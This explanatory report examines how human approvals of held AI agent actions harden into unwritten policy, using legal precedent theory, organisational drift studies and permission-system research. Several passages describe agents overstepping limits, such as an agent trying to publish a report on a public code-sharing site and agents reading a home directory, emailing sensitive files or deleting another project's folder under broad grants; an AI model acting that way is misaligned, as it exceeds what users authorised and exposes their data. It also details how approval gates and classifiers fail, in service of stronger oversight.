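# How human approvals of held AI agent actions become unwritten policy

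## Review queues for agent actions and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose actions, and carries them out without waiting for a person at every step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Much of the research on approving agent actions concerns coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines these as tools that use language models and can call other software to do development work. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages.

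Some agent actions can do damage, so many agents stop before certain steps and wait for a person to approve or reject them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. Each decision concerns a single action, but products store decisions, reviewers remember them and colleagues copy them. An organisation can end up with a working rule about what its agents may do that nobody adopted. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard has reason to ask how often this happens, and how.

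### How a hold works

The model in an agent proposes an action by outputting a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the command to run or the text to write to a file. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, reads the call and executes it. A hold keeps the software from executing the call until someone decides on the proposed action.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes one review mechanism in *Human in the loop*. A layer of code between the model and its tools checks each tool call against a policy the developer configured. If the policy requires review, the layer halts the agent and saves its state so that work can resume when a reviewer responds.

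*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's operations by risk to determine which calls to hold. Reads go ahead without review, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval, possibly from several people. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about which tier applies, because hostile text that reaches the agent could also lead a language model to label a risky operation as low-risk.

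The reviewer then needs enough information to judge the action. AWS asks developers to store the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences before notifying anyone. Many prompts fall well short of that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, attributes the problem to uninformative prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. It notes that a prompt for a routine-looking installation script shows one short command, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

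If nobody answers in time, AWS's usual fallback is to block the operation. Whatever the outcome, the system should log who decided, what they decided and why, and the times of the notice and the response.

A reviewer can have up to four ways of answering:

- *Approve once.* The action runs as proposed, and the next one like it will raise the question again.
- *Approve always.* The answer becomes a standing rule, a stored instruction that covers all later actions of a given kind. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant.
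- *Edit.* The reviewer changes the arguments and lets the altered action run. LangChain gives the example of correcting an email's recipient.
- *Refuse.* The action does not run, and the reviewer may attach a reason that goes back to the agent.

Few products offer all four. Wang and colleagues found that the most common arrangement is allow or deny with an option to remember the choice. In a typical prompt shown by Anthropic, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks whether to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user can answer "yes" or "no", or choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. Someone who picks that last option creates a rule for every future session in that code repository, quite possibly while thinking about one test run.

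AWS does not object to standing rules for routine operations, which is reasonable because a person who approves the same harmless request fifty times a day provides little supervision. With a standing rule, a person exercises judgement when granting the rule instead of before each action. AWS therefore wants each grant limited to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, open to audit and easy to revoke. It advises against approving all future operations of a type with no limit on their parameters.

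### Who answers

The person who answers an approval prompt may be the one who gave the agent its task. Claude Code's prompts work this way, as do most that researchers have studied. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that every mechanism agents deploy in practice routes decisions through the user.

The alternative is a queue with its own staff. AWS describes workflows that pause, pass the request to an approval application and wait for someone in a separate reviewer role. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a similar step, in which the system suspends the agent and sends the decision to a higher authority, which can be a person, another workflow or an agent with wider permissions. Workload problems take a different form in a staffed queue than in a prompt to a single user. *Risks and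 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, each person's approvals per hour and how long each item stays open. When the load passes the limit, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers.

In this report, "review queue" covers both approval prompts shown to the user and queues staffed by separate reviewers. A user knows what the task was and wants it finished. A separate reviewer has less stake in the result and depends on whatever context the system supplies. A user also decides alone, whereas reviewers who share a queue can disagree with one another and look up what a colleague did last time.

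Most of the evidence about agents concerns users. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about agents they use themselves, and Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about theirs. Studies like these provide a good deal of evidence about attention but rather little about how a decision passes from one reviewer to the next.

### A log file and four links

Suppose a coding agent is tracking down a crash in a company's billing program. The crash comes from a database library that another firm maintains, and that firm's support site invites customers to upload log files. The agent proposes a command to send `billing.log` there. The system holds the command because it would move data out of the company's network, one of the actions for which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a human checkpoint. The request goes to a reviewer who has forty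 other requests waiting. The reviewer recognizes the library's name and releases the upload after four seconds without opening the file. The log contains only timestamps and error codes, so the upload does no harm.

The case is invented, but agents do propose similar actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer, a classifier that decides in place of a person, blocked it.

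In the billing example, four links lead from the single upload to an unwritten policy.

1. *The hold.* A check stops the upload before the file leaves the company.
2. *The release.* A person lets it go ahead.
3. *The reuse.* The release settles a later case. Perhaps the reviewer chose "always", and the next upload to that site raises no question. Perhaps nobody stored anything, and a second reviewer finds the earlier upload in the history and takes it as reason enough.
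4. *The spread.* A developer copies the settings into a project whose logs contain customers' names. Someone else reasons that if one support site is acceptable, another must be. Half a year later the company's agents routinely send logs to outside firms, and no one has ever decided that they should.

At the third link, the release has become a precedent, a past decision that counts because someone made it and not only because it was right. By the fourth, there is a de facto policy, a pattern that works as a rule even though no one in authority adopted it.

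The hurried release did no harm at the second link. It causes trouble when a later reader takes "released" to mean that someone examined the file and found it fit to send. If the log records only the decision, that reader can't tell a considered release from a four-second one, which is a good practical reason for AWS's advice to record the rationale too.

The chain can also break or lead to legitimate policy. If the company's security team reviews the support site, decides that error logs may go there and writes this down, reusing the first release follows written policy.

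### Rubber-stamping, and what an approval rate can show

Rubber-stamping means approving requests almost regardless of what they contain. The four-second release was rubber-stamping if the reviewer would have made the same decision had `billing.log` contained a password.

A fast approval is only weak evidence of a careless review, because a reviewer who knows the site and the log format may need no more than four seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes recording how often reviewers approve an action without opening the available evidence. This is a better measure than speed, but a reviewer who knows the system well may not need to open the evidence either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a more direct test, which is to plant known-bad items among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

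The number most often at hand is the approval rate, and it is tempting to read too much into it. Let *h* be the share of held actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmless actions that a reviewer releases, and *b* the share of harmful ones that the same reviewer releases. Then

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *s* + *h* × *b*

Suppose 30 of 1,000 held uploads are harmful. A perfect reviewer releases the 970 harmless ones and refuses the rest, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random, without reading any of them, has the same approval rate but releases about 29 of the 30 harmful files. When harmful actions are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on *s* rather than on *b*, which is what matters for safety. If 1% of held actions are harmful, going from catching all of them to catching none raises the approval rate by only one percentage point.

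Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It infers that many users are clicking by reflex, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The inference may well be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it.

### Inconsistency and drift

Reviewer inconsistency means that two reviewers, or one reviewer on two occasions, decide the same case differently. If the morning reviewer releases `billing.log` and the afternoon reviewer would have refused it given the same context, the outcome depends on when the agent asked. This matters especially for the third link, because the first answer is the one later reviewers find in the history.

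Inconsistency is a separate fault from rubber-stamping. Two careful reviewers may disagree often because the company has never told them what a log file may contain, while two who approve everything always agree. The approval rate doesn't measure consistency either, since two reviewers who each refuse 30 of the same 1,000 uploads may be refusing the same 30 or entirely different ones.

Drift is a gradual change in what reviewers release that no new evidence or authorised decision explains. Suppose that in January the reviewers release only logs without customer data, and only to the library's maker, but by June they release full logs to any firm with a support page. This change is drift unless a decision or evidence explains it, such as the security team approving those firms in March, or months of checks showing that the agent reliably strips customer data before it uploads.

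Drift is the hardest of the faults to demonstrate, because the requests change too. A rising approval rate may mean that reviewers have become laxer or that the agent has improved. Reviewers can also drift while the rate stays flat, if the agent proposes riskier uploads each month and they keep releasing the same share. One remedy is to show reviewers a fixed set of old cases again months later and compare their answers. This rules out a change in the cases, but someone still has to check whether an authorised decision in the meantime explains any difference.

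### Measuring agreement with kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each released and refused actions at random, at their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

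Suppose the morning and afternoon reviewers each judge the same 100 held uploads independently.

| | Afternoon: release | Afternoon: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning: release** | 84 | 6 |
| **Morning: refuse** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 cases, so *p*ₒ = 0.88, which sounds reassuring. But each releases 90% of the uploads, and two people doing that at random would both release 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So *p*ₑ = 0.82, and

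κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Most of the two reviewers' apparent agreement comes from both releasing nearly everything. A second opinion would be useful on refusals, but both reviewers refused only 4 of the 16 actions that at least one of them refused.

Kappa depends on how common refusals are. If each reviewer had refused half the uploads, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76, so values from queues with very different refusal rates are hard to compare. If both reviewers release everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A high kappa does not mean that the decisions were right, since two reviewers also agree when they both overlook the same password. Calculating kappa requires two judgements of the same case, and someone has to arrange the second because ordinary permission prompts are answered only once, by one user.

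### Which evidence bears on which link

No known study follows a single release through all four links, so the evidence has to be combined from studies of separate links. Descriptions of agent systems show what the systems can hold and what they store, which covers the first link and the mechanical side of the third. Experiments can test the second link because the experimenter knows which requests were harmful. Usage records from coding agents show large numbers of releases and saved rules, but usually not whether a given release was a mistake. Outside AI, hospital records of overridden medication alerts have much the same strength and weakness. Studies of content moderation can test agreement at the second link and, where rulings are public, whether a ruling is reused. Field studies of security analysts are best suited to observing the fourth link, because habits pass between colleagues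 without leaving much in a log. Studies that train models on human approvals test one special form of reuse. Legal and organisational theory explains why reuse and spread might happen but does not measure how often they do. Trials of remedies can test any link they change.

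## Legal and organisational theory on how one decision governs the next

A reviewer follows precedent when they have doubts about a log but release it because a colleague released an earlier one, `billing.log`. A reviewer who instead takes the earlier release as a sign that such logs are safe is not following precedent. The two decisions look the same in a record of releases, but if it turns out that nobody opened `billing.log`, the reviewer who took its release as a sign of safety will probably reconsider, while the one following precedent may not.

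### Precedents, examples, habits and rules

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1987 article "Precedent" centres on this contrast. *Separation of Powers and the Horizontal Force of Precedent* (Murphy, 2003) quotes its main claim, that in an argument from precedent a past decision has weight now even if we believe it was wrong. Schauer's later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) gives the example of a cook who boils an egg for six minutes, likes the result, and boils the next one for six minutes too. The cook has learned the right time from the first egg but has no obligation to repeat it. Similarly, a judge in another state may follow a New Jersey ruling on car warranties because it is convincing. A lower court in New Jersey has to follow that ruling even if its judge thinks it mistaken, and the ruling works as a precedent only in this second case.

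The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. A past decision has theoretical authority if its circumstances, such as who made it, on what evidence and with how much time, give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if later decision-makers must follow it whatever its merits. The four-second release of `billing.log` has hardly any theoretical authority. Courts give precedents practical authority through an explicit doctrine. Review queues have none, so it is unclear why a reviewer would follow a release that looks doubtful.

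*Precedent as Permission*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, suggests how past decisions can influence later ones even without a duty to follow them. Judges can use a past decision to reach a fairly good answer quickly and to resist pressure to decide otherwise. Both uses would suit a reviewer with forty requests waiting. If the second upload causes trouble, the reviewer can point to the approval of the first. When nearly every past decision is a release, the reviewer can easily justify another release but will find very little in the history to support a refusal.

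A habit also differs from a precedent. A reviewer who approves everything is predictable, but the habit gives colleagues no reason to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company that orders stationery from one supplier in January. The supplier may hope for another order, but the company has set no precedent for itself.

Unlike a precedent, a rule has settled wording. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That decision could cover drinks, everything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Later courts look to the earlier court's reasoning to decide which. The release of `billing.log` could likewise mean "error logs may go to this site", "logs may go to a library's maker" or "files may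 go to outside firms", but there is no reasoning to narrow it down. A precedent's scope is hard to settle even with a full written opinion. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) cites scholars who still disagree about whether an opinion's authority comes from its holding, its central ruling on the law.

Most court decisions set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. Most releases also settle a question of fact. The reviewer of `billing.log` had to decide whether one file was fit to send, and a sound answer would have been a finding about that file. Problems start when later reviewers treat that answer as a ruling on all files of the same type.

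### The result model, applied to the log file

The philosopher John Horty has defended the result model, a version of precedent precise enough for a computer to apply. It uses only the facts and outcome of a past case and ignores the reasons the decision-maker gave, so it suits review queues, which often record no reasons.

The first step is to describe each case by its factors, meaning facts that favour one side. Suppose the company recognises these factors for the first upload:

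- For release: the recipient maintains the library that crashed (*maker*), and the log contains only timestamps and error codes (*clean*).
- Against release: the file leaves the company's network (*outside*), and the agent picked the destination without being told to (*unasked*).

The morning reviewer released it. A new case is at least as strong for release if it has every factor for release that the old one had, and no factor against release that the old one lacked. The reviewer must then release it too. In symbols, let *P* and *Q* be the factors for and against release in the old case, and *P′* and *Q′* those in the new one. A past release requires a new release when

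*P* ⊆ *P′* and *Q′* ⊆ *Q*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A past refusal requires a new refusal when the reverse holds, *P′* ⊆ *P* and *Q* ⊆ *Q′*.

If the same recipient has since signed a confidentiality agreement, the case for sending a similar log is stronger than before, so the reviewer must release it. If the next log contains customers' names, it lacks the factor *clean* and adds a factor against release, so the morning release does not determine the decision. Because the model does not weigh factors against each other, the reviewer may also decide either way on a new upload with one extra factor on each side, however trivial the one against may be.

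Strict reuse of past decisions cannot loosen standards by itself. Suppose a reviewer must release a second case because it is at least as strong as one already released. Any later case at least as strong as the second is also at least as strong as the first, so the second release adds nothing to what past decisions require. The range of required releases grows only when a reviewer releases something that past decisions had left open. An organisation worried about drift could therefore learn more from watching those releases than from watching the required ones.

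Second, the protection depends on the list of factors. The morning reviewer never opened `billing.log`. If the record contains only *maker*, *outside* and *unasked*, and the next reviewer doesn't open the file either, a log full of customers' names will produce the same record, and the model will require its release.

### When the second reviewer disagrees

In the afternoon, a reviewer gets another log for the same site. This time the user named the destination in the task, so *unasked* is absent and the case for release is stronger than it was in the morning. The reviewer refuses anyway. This makes the history inconsistent, because under the result model the morning decision required a release.

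| New upload | For release | Against release | After the morning decision | After both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | maker, clean | outside, unasked | release | open |
| Recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement | maker, clean, agreement | outside, unasked | release | release |
| Log contains customers' names | maker | outside, unasked, names | open | refuse |
| Agreement signed, but recipient stores files abroad | maker, clean, agreement | outside, unasked, abroad | open | open |

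Despite the contradiction, the two decisions can still govern other cases. If the agreement is in place, only the morning release applies, because the afternoon reviewer did not face such a strong case for release. If the log contains customers' names, only the refusal applies. The history can no longer settle the original upload, because the two decisions now require opposite answers to it.

Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) reaches a similar result for Horty's reason model, a related theory that also records the reason behind each decision. The model originally required each new decision to keep the whole set of cases consistent, which is impossible once the set contains a contradiction. Canavotto studies a replacement Horty had suggested, which permits a decision if it adds no new contradiction. The paper proves that under this rule at least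 one decision is always permissible, and nobody is ever required to decide both ways. If we treat all the factors on the winning side as each reviewer's reason, the rule gives the same answers for the four uploads in the table.

In some remaining cases, either decision contradicts a precedent and either is allowed. Canavotto proposes comparing how many past decisions each option contradicts and how many support it. That may be sensible for courts, but it would be risky in a queue where 97% of past decisions are releases. Releases would usually outnumber other decisions in the comparison, and careless releases would count as much as careful ones. No such rule can show which of the two reviewers was right, so someone has to look at the uploads to find out.

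### Routines under a heavy caseload

Policy can also arise without anyone consulting a past decision. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. He argued that their decisions, routines and devices for coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature may promise individual attention, but a welfare office with too many clients can't give it, so the policy the public experiences is whatever the office does instead.

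The process begins when caseloads prevent staff from responding to each person's needs, as they were trained to do. They instead sort people into types and handle each type in a standard way. Over time they lower their expectations and come to see the compromise as experience or realism. Lipsky allows that this mass processing can be fair and appropriate at its best, but at its worst it becomes favouritism and stereotyping.

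Reviewers of agent actions face similar time pressure. If each of five reviewers has four seconds per request, all five may start releasing any upload to a recognised software firm, without discussing it or looking at one another's decisions. Hiding past decisions would not stop this, because it results from the workload they share. The parallel is imperfect because the customers named in a log file, unlike a welfare claimant who can complain at the counter, don't know that a reviewer is deciding about them. Lipsky's account also rests on observation of public agencies and describes central tendencies, so it doesn't show how often such routines replace official policy.

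### Challenger and the Black Hawks

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the limit of what is acceptable can keep moving. She examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Vaughan calls what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a standard become so routine that insiders no longer see them as departures.

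In Vaughan's account, engineers found damage, investigated it, formally accepted the risk and flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original standard. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* says that NASA waived the requirements for O-rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Each time, the backup ring had held. Astronomy magazine's account of Vaughan's theory notes that staff followed every prescribed procedure.

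One part of the Challenger history closely resembles a hold and its releases. In July 1985, after a backup O-ring showed erosion, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. He was authorised to do so, but senior officials at the readiness review for that flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, so they did not know that waiving it had become normal.

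Earlier approvals also made a later refusal harder to defend. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, made their first recommendation against a launch because of the forecast cold. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that they sent NASA the same data they had used to support earlier launches.

Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains a military accident by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq, working under a radar control aircraft, mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). According to Snook, a US Army officer, units adapt general rules to their own daily work, and the adaptations cause no trouble while the units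 have little to do with one another. When an unusual situation brings the units together, each expects the others to be following the original rules.

A company's billing team might similarly come to release every log to the library's maker, while the customer-data team assumes that someone checks all outgoing files for names. Both practices could work for months, until an agent sends a file containing both billing records and customer data. An auditor who compares decisions with the written rule should notice Snook's kind of drift. Vaughan's kind is harder to catch that way, because each official acceptance becomes part of the record people use to judge the next case.

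Both authors worked backwards from disasters. They show in detail how gradual change can end in catastrophe, but not how often organisations relax a standard without harm, or turn out to have been right to do so.

### Telling drift from learning

The Challenger case complicates the definition of drift as a change that no new evidence or authorised decision explains, because NASA had evidence from flights that returned safely and waivers signed by officials. Distinguishing drift from legitimate learning therefore also requires examining how good the evidence was and what the officials had authority to decide.

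A harmless outcome counts for little if a harmful one would have looked the same. Suppose each release of a certain kind has probability *p* of doing harm, and the company notices a given harm with probability *d*. If the releases are independent, the chance that *n* of them pass without visible trouble is

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If *p* = 5%, *n* = 50 and the company notices every harm, the chance of 50 quiet releases is about 8%, so a quiet record is fairly strong evidence that the true risk is below 5%. If the company notices only one harm in ten, the chance is about 78%, and the quiet record is very weak evidence. Leaked log files seem much closer to the second case, since the company may never learn who read them. A safe shuttle landing is easier to observe, but seals that held on that flight could still fail on a colder day.

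When reviewers loosen their standard, the change reflects learning if someone has opened a sample of the released files and counted those with sensitive data, and if the looser standard applies only to the kinds of file sampled. The new standard should be compared with the original one, because each of a series of small steps can look reasonable beside the step before. Someone with authority over the standard should also know that it has moved. Mulloy had the power to waive a constraint for one flight, but that did not mean senior officials knew the standard had moved.

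### A test for de facto policy

The theories above describe how unwritten policy forms but supply no ready test for it. The following one is this report's own. A pattern of releases is a de facto policy if it meets three conditions:

1. Past releases predict what reviewers do better than the written rule does.
2. A reviewer who departs from past releases has to justify it, while one who follows them does not.
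3. Nobody with authority over the rule adopted the pattern.

An organisation can check the first condition by noting, for each of last month's decisions, what the written rule required and what reviewers did in the most similar earlier case, then comparing how well each predicts the decisions where the two disagree. Accuracy across the whole queue would mislead for the same reason as a high approval rate. The first condition is too easy to meet if the rule is too vague to predict anything, and software that applies an earlier approval to later cases can make it true automatically. In both situations, the conclusion has to rest on the other two conditions.

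The test is hard to apply to a team of careful reviewers. Suppose the written rule bans all uploads to outside firms, but three reviewers open every log, find only error codes and release it without looking at past decisions. Past releases predict their decisions better than the ban does, and no one in authority approved the practice. Whether it is a policy depends on the second condition. If a reviewer can refuse a harmless log by citing the ban, and colleagues accept the refusal, the three only share a judgement that the ban is too strict. If colleagues reply that the team always releases those logs, the practice works as a rule. The company could find out by asking one reviewer to apply the written rule for a week and seeing who, if anyone, objects.

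Suppose the head of security receives a monthly summary that lists "vendor uploads: 212" and never comments on it. Reviewers who refuse such uploads have to explain themselves, so the first two conditions hold. The third depends on whether the head of security adopted the practice by staying silent. The test should count silence as adoption only if the person understood what the uploads contained and could have stopped them. A line in a summary is not enough to show this. If the head of security had read a sample of the logs and decided to leave the practice alone, it would be official policy, though badly documented. Authority to approve a single release should not count as authority to adopt the practice. If it did, every authorised reviewer would adopt policy with each approval, and the third condition could never be met.

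### The common-law objection

It may not be a problem in itself that reviewers' individual approvals grow into general rules, since English and American judges also built general rules out of single disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most common-law countries contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and trusts still have no foundation in legislation. These areas of law work well enough for people to run businesses by them. A rule that grows out of real cases may also fit them better than one that a security team writes in advance.

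The objection has force, particularly on workload and predictability. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned that judges' labour would reach "the breaking point" if every case could reopen every past decision. It also quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought that in most matters settling a question is more important than settling it correctly. People who build agents would likewise benefit from knowing which actions reviewers will release. But Brandeis's argument works best when errors are tolerable and people need to plan around the answer, and it is much weaker for an upload that nobody can take back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that treating people equally requires courts to repeat their mistakes, although it accepts that predictability can sometimes justify following an erroneous decision.

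Courts also have safeguards that most review queues lack. A common-law judgment typically sets out the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. Later courts use the reasoning to decide how far the ruling extends. They may also distinguish a precedent, which means they decline to follow it because the facts differ in a relevant way. A record containing only a command and the word "approved" gives a later reviewer little basis for distinguishing the earlier case from a new one. AWS's advice to log the rationale would help if reviewers write a real one.

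In court, each party has a reason to raise facts that the other would rather leave out. An approval prompt usually presents only the agent's side. When an agent asks to upload a file for its user, for example, nobody represents the customers whose names may be in it.

Appeals correct some of the errors that remain. In a queue, a wrongly refused user can complain or try again, but a wrongly released upload leaves no disappointed user to object. Corrections would then mostly turn refusals into releases, so past decisions as a whole would become more permissive even if reviewers erred equally often in both directions. This argument rests on incentives, not measurements. Organisations could change the incentives by having someone challenge a sample of releases. Some bodies that review content-moderation decisions already publish reasoned rulings.

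Courts with heavy caseloads have another way to limit what a decision governs. Murphy describes rules that let American federal appeals courts issue "unpublished" opinions that are available online but do not bind later panels of judges. In 2000 Judge Richard Arnold held the practice unconstitutional, in a decision his court later vacated as moot. A year later Judge Alex Kozinski defended it as a proper response to the courts' workload. The "approve once" button is also meant to limit a decision to one case, but unlike an unpublished opinion, the approval usually carries no notice that later reviewers should not rely on it.

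## System designs that turn an approval into a standing rule

Permission software can store a user's approval, compare later actions with it and let the matching ones run without a prompt. No one then decides whether the earlier approval covers the new action. Designs differ in what they store, how they match later actions to it, how broadly one approval applies and how a user can withdraw it.

### Permission for a whole tool

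The crudest design stores only the name of a tool. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface to file systems, email and other services. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that MCP requires applications to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but provides no way to limit that consent to particular arguments or withdraw it later. Applications typically offer two buttons for each tool, "allow once" and "always allow".

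In the main example, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow" for the search tool. Later in the same task, the agent searches the whole home directory, and the application runs the search without another prompt because the tool's name has not changed. The agent then emails sensitive files from that directory with an email tool the user had also approved, so it had a valid permission at every step.

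Because the rule matches only the tool's name, it covers every argument the tool can be given. A permission for a file-system tool can cover both listing a folder and deleting it. Some applications let users tie a rule to one project. This limits when the rule applies but not what the tool can reach, so a search that starts in the sales project can still read the home directory. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' permission decisions depend on an action's scope and risk, the task and the environment, none of which a tool's name indicates.

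Li and colleagues collected 50 sessions of ordinary work from six developers at two companies. They judged that 291 of the agents' 1,435 tool calls, about one in five, went beyond what the user had authorised. When they replayed the sessions with "always allow" switched on, the setting caught none of the 291. This follows from the design, because nothing triggers a second prompt once the rule exists. The count of 291 is more informative, though it depends on the researchers' own definition of a boundary and includes calls that did no harm.

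Li and colleagues also replayed the sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides which calls to approve. It stopped six of the 291. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. The researchers do not count this as a defect, since auto mode checks whether an action looks dangerous in itself and keeps no record of what the user agreed to.

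### Permission up to a boundary

ConLeash, the system Li and colleagues built, stores more about each approval. It sits between the agent and its tools and describes every call along four dimensions:

- where the data comes from (*l*ᵢ)
- where the data goes (*l*ₒ)
- whether the data is sensitive (*τ*)
- what the call does, such as read, write, delete or execute (*E*)

An earlier approval, with values marked by a prime, covers a new call if

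*l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′, *τ* ⊆ *τ*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

where ⊑ means "is the same as, or narrower than". For local files, the scale runs from one exact file to its folder to the whole machine. As in Horty's result model, a past decision settles a new case only if the new one is no worse in any respect.

If a user has approved reading non-sensitive files from the sales folder into the agent's working context, ConLeash lets the agent search that folder again without a prompt. It still asks the user before the agent searches the home directory (a different source), deletes a price list (a different effect), or emails the list to a customer (a different destination). If several saved rules cover the same call, ConLeash applies the most specific ones and asks the user if those conflict.

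The prompt lets the user choose how broad an approval to give. For a file at `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user might allow that file, everything in its folder, or everything under `/project/src/`. The system saves the choice as a rule.

Li and colleagues also describe a theoretical version in which the software would choose how broad the rules are by finding the smallest set that reproduces the user's past decisions. This would work badly for anyone who rarely refuses. If a user has approved every request so far, a few rules that allow nearly everything would reproduce those decisions. The working system leaves the choice to the user, who at least sees a rule's scope before it takes effect.

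Even a person may choose a rule that is too broad or too narrow. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for permission assistants and ran six designs through three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the simulations showed that a rule suitable for one case may not fit a later one. No design did best in every scenario, and Brigham and colleagues conclude that designers have to allow for users who tire of prompts. Because the users were simulated, the results can't show how often real people would create rules that don't fit later cases.

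ConLeash partly guards against rules that turn out too broad by letting users write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside `/project/` to external recipients. No approval overrides these prohibitions. The system tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so an agent can't evade a prohibition by compressing a file first. Users can add prohibitions at any time to narrow an approval they regret, but they can't set a time limit because the rule language can't express "allow for today".

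The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps in total. A language model generated the sequences from the descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The agent stayed within its permissions in 203 sequences, exceeded an approval in 640, and broke a prohibition in 141. ConLeash decided 98.2% of the steps correctly. It got every step right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server and 82.6% of those that used several. It caught 278 of the 291 crossings in the real sessions.

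Many of its errors come from the step before the containment check, where a language model translates each raw call into the four dimensions. If the model labels a file of customer names as non-sensitive, the check can work correctly and still release the file. A reviewer who never opens `billing.log` creates the same problem for the result model. Translation is also slow, at 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the check.

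The benchmark's correct answers come from simulating which calls the user's earlier consent would cover. A perfect score would mean ConLeash never went beyond an approval. The benchmark does not test whether the approval was sensible.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary tool-level prompt, completing three tasks with each. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, about 3.5 times the 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen of them preferred ConLeash, and they felt more confident about the scope of what they had granted. Li and colleagues reasonably count the extra standing rules as a gain for security because each rule has a boundary. But only three of the 16 had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, so people may have created some of these rules without much thought, though a narrow rule can do less damage.

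### When one decision entails another

With ConLeash, the user chooses how far an approval extends. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi et al., 2026) presents ARIEL, a system designed to derive the extent from the user's other decisions. ARIEL handles third-party requests for a user's data. It stores each past request with the user's verdict and five details: the type of data, whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or conditions.

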